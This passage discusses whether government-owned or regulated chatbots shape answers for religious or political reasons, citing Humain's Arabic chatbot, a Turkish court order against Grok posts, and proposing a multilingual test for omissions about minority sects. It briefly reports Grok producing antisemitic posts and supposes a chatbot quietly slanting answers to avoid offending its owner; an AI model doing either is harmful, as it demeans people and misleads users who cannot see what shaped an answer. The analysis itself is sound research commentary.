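Products owned by governments are harder to classify. Humain, an AI company that belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 and promoted the chatbot's knowledge of Islamic culture and values. Saudis can use other chatbots, so this is not a mandate. But Humain has an obvious reason to avoid answers that would offend its owner, and a user might not be able to tell whether a religious or a political judgement shaped an answer.

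In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after prosecutors alleged that they insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values. The authorities relied on existing laws against such insults and treated the posts like other banned web content. The order did not require xAI to remove anything from the model. Grok also produced antisemitic posts that week, so xAI had its own reasons to make the chatbot more restrained.

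These examples are weak evidence about models removing content for religious reasons. They are companies' descriptions of their products and one court order, and they don't show what any of the models leaves out. Noels and colleagues asked about political figures and the Oversight Board asked about governments, so neither study provides that evidence.

A better test would be to ask many models the same questions about minority sects, converts and religious satire in several languages. It would need to check for omissions as well as refusals, because a model could answer every question about a persecuted sect and still describe it only in its opponents' terms.
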